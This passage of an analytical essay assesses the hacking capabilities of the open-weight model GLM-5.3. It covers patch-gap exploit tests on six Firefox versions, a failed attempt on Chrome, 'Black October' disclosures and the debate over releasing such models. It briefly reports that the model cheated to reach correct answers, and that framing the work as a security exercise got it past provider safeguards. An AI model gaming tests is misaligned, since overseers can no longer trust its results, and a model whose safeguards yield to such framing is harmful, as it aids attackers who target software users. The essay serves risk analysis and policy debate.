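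GLM-5.3 was still weaker than the best closed models. It completed far fewer multi-stage attacks than GPT-6 Astra in similar tests by the security company Irregular, and it partly relied on memory to find flaws in public code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it also violated instructions in separate tests, another reason to treat its scores with caution.

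Frontier models had also improved since Mythos Preview. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, but it was still several months behind the best closed models. It matched Mythos Preview in building exploits, but not necessarily in the other tasks an attack requires.

Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has been calling for regulation while preparing to go public. Anthropic designed one of the two tests and supported the development of the other, which Carnegie Mellon University built. Its claim that simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards but not Claude's also helps advertise Claude. The capability results are more credible because a company has little commercial reason to announce that a rival's free model is nearly as good as the one it considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic also says its findings broadly match CAISI's.

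### Six versions of Firefox

ExploitBench uses flaws that browser developers fixed long ago. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tests something closer to a real attack by using the patch gap. Mozilla publishes repaired code before it ships the update that contains it, so an attacker can study the repair while users still have the flaw.

Researchers at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. They built a realistic offline environment and gave the model only information that was public when each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours to produce a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six versions, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest success took 12 hours.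 No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

The $1,000 figure excludes the cost of getting started. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including the test environment and early trials, or at least $17,000 per version. They set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a person might not have that much money or the patience to build the set-up. Someone who has built it, though, can attack the next version for about $1,000 and could sell the set-up to others.

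The six successes are also not six independent pieces of evidence, because the attacks on the most recent versions all needed the same previously unpublished second flaw. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, although the researchers also spent around $100,000 on that attempt. They caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed, but the result fits the earlier point that a well-funded company can defend its software much better than most. It also suggests that scores on ExploitBench, which tests models on flaws from Chrome, overstate what the model can do to an up-to-date version of Chrome.

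In 2017, hospitals that had installed Microsoft's fix were safe from the flaw the WannaCry worm used. During Firefox's patch gap, though, even careful users have no update to install. Both browsers now ship updates every week, but if a fix becomes public just after one update, users wait almost seven days for the next. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would then have nearly five days to use it.

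Faster discovery of flaws can therefore make users less safe for a while, because every published fix gives attackers a clue about the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, then deliver them to users more quickly. This is fairly easy for a browser developer such as Mozilla, which could change its release process much faster than a hospital could replace old equipment. Developers who keep their code secret are safer for now, but Mythos has already worked out what Microsoft's Windows updates fixed without access to the source code. Ament and colleagues have not tested whether open models can do this too.

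### Predictions of disaster

People made very different predictions in April about what would happen if such a model became widely available. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Mowshowitz expected "chaos". *New Sages Unrivalled* described a tool that could damage critical infrastructure and government services in every country. Amodei's warning in May was milder. He feared an enormous increase in breaches and in the financial damage to schools, hospitals and banks from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* described the danger as real but more limited than Anthropic had implied.

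The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the gloomier predictions had failed. In an article written some weeks before the end of October, he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that there was little public evidence of much change. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought publication would have led to more security incidents and sped up existing trends, but not created a new kind of risk.

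When GLM-5.3 became public, defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for almost five months. Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws that attackers could still have exploited in April. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release could mean that the capability is less dangerous than people feared, or that Glasswing had removed many of the easiest targets. Lambert's evidence fits both explanations, so it is a poor guide to what an open release in April would have done.

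Just after his article appeared, disclosures of serious flaws rose sharply. Developers and security teams called the period "Black October". The disclosures included flaws in GitLab, which many companies use to manage their code, and a flaw nicknamed PHP2Shell. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals while it dealt with a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert does not attribute the theft to an AI model, and notes that cryptocurrency hacks are a poor indicator of new harm because the industry has a long history of them.

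Black October is ambiguous evidence. A successful defensive effort would produce many disclosures, because people often report flaws so that others can fix them. Some of the flaws may have been reported in the spring or summer, since Anthropic's policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. But each disclosure also gives attackers a chance to study the fix before owners have installed it, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that emergency responders were overstretched.

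Lambert partly retreated on 30 October, writing that he still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to be forced into expensive changes in how it works. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had spoken of a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. He thought the disruption so far was confined to organisations that run large digital products, though that could change.

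He also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. An attacker using the Firefox exploit would still have to bring people to the malicious page and profit from the stolen files. Saxe draws a more worrying conclusion from a similar observation in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that most cybercrime isn't limited by any single task, so what matters is a private AI agent that can help with many of them, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network. He therefore considers GLM-5.2 already dangerous, even though it built no full exploits in the July tests. If Saxe is right, the harm would probably show up as a gradual rise in ordinary crime, which is much harder to trace to one model than a sudden disaster.

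Attackers use openly available AI. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. The attack could not have used GLM-5.3's published weights, because Z.ai released them days after the report. "Open-source agents" may also refer to the software that directs a model, in which case the model could have been closed.

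By the end of October, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about nine weeks. WannaCry appeared four weeks after the exploit it used leaked, so nine weeks is long enough to count against the prediction that an open model of this kind would cause immediate, worldwide damage. It is too short to rule out a slower rise in crime, and a state preparing an attack might choose to wait. On the evidence up to then, GLM-5.3 gives premise 1 little support, because its spread greatly increased the work of defending the internet but fell far short of causing a catastrophe.

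That result would be much less reassuring for biology. Defenders could not use early access to a model to fix the weakness in advance, and nine quiet weeks would be little evidence of safety if a single attack could kill millions. But a biological capability might spread more slowly, because a developer trying to catch up could not train for it as quickly as Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to hack.

A stronger hacking model could also break the pattern. Attackers who use GLM-5.3 still have to do much of the work between building an exploit and causing serious damage, which is partly why Lambert expects society to cope. GPT-6 Astra can already do more of that work, and the next open model may too. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and Ament and colleagues say early test results suggest it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.
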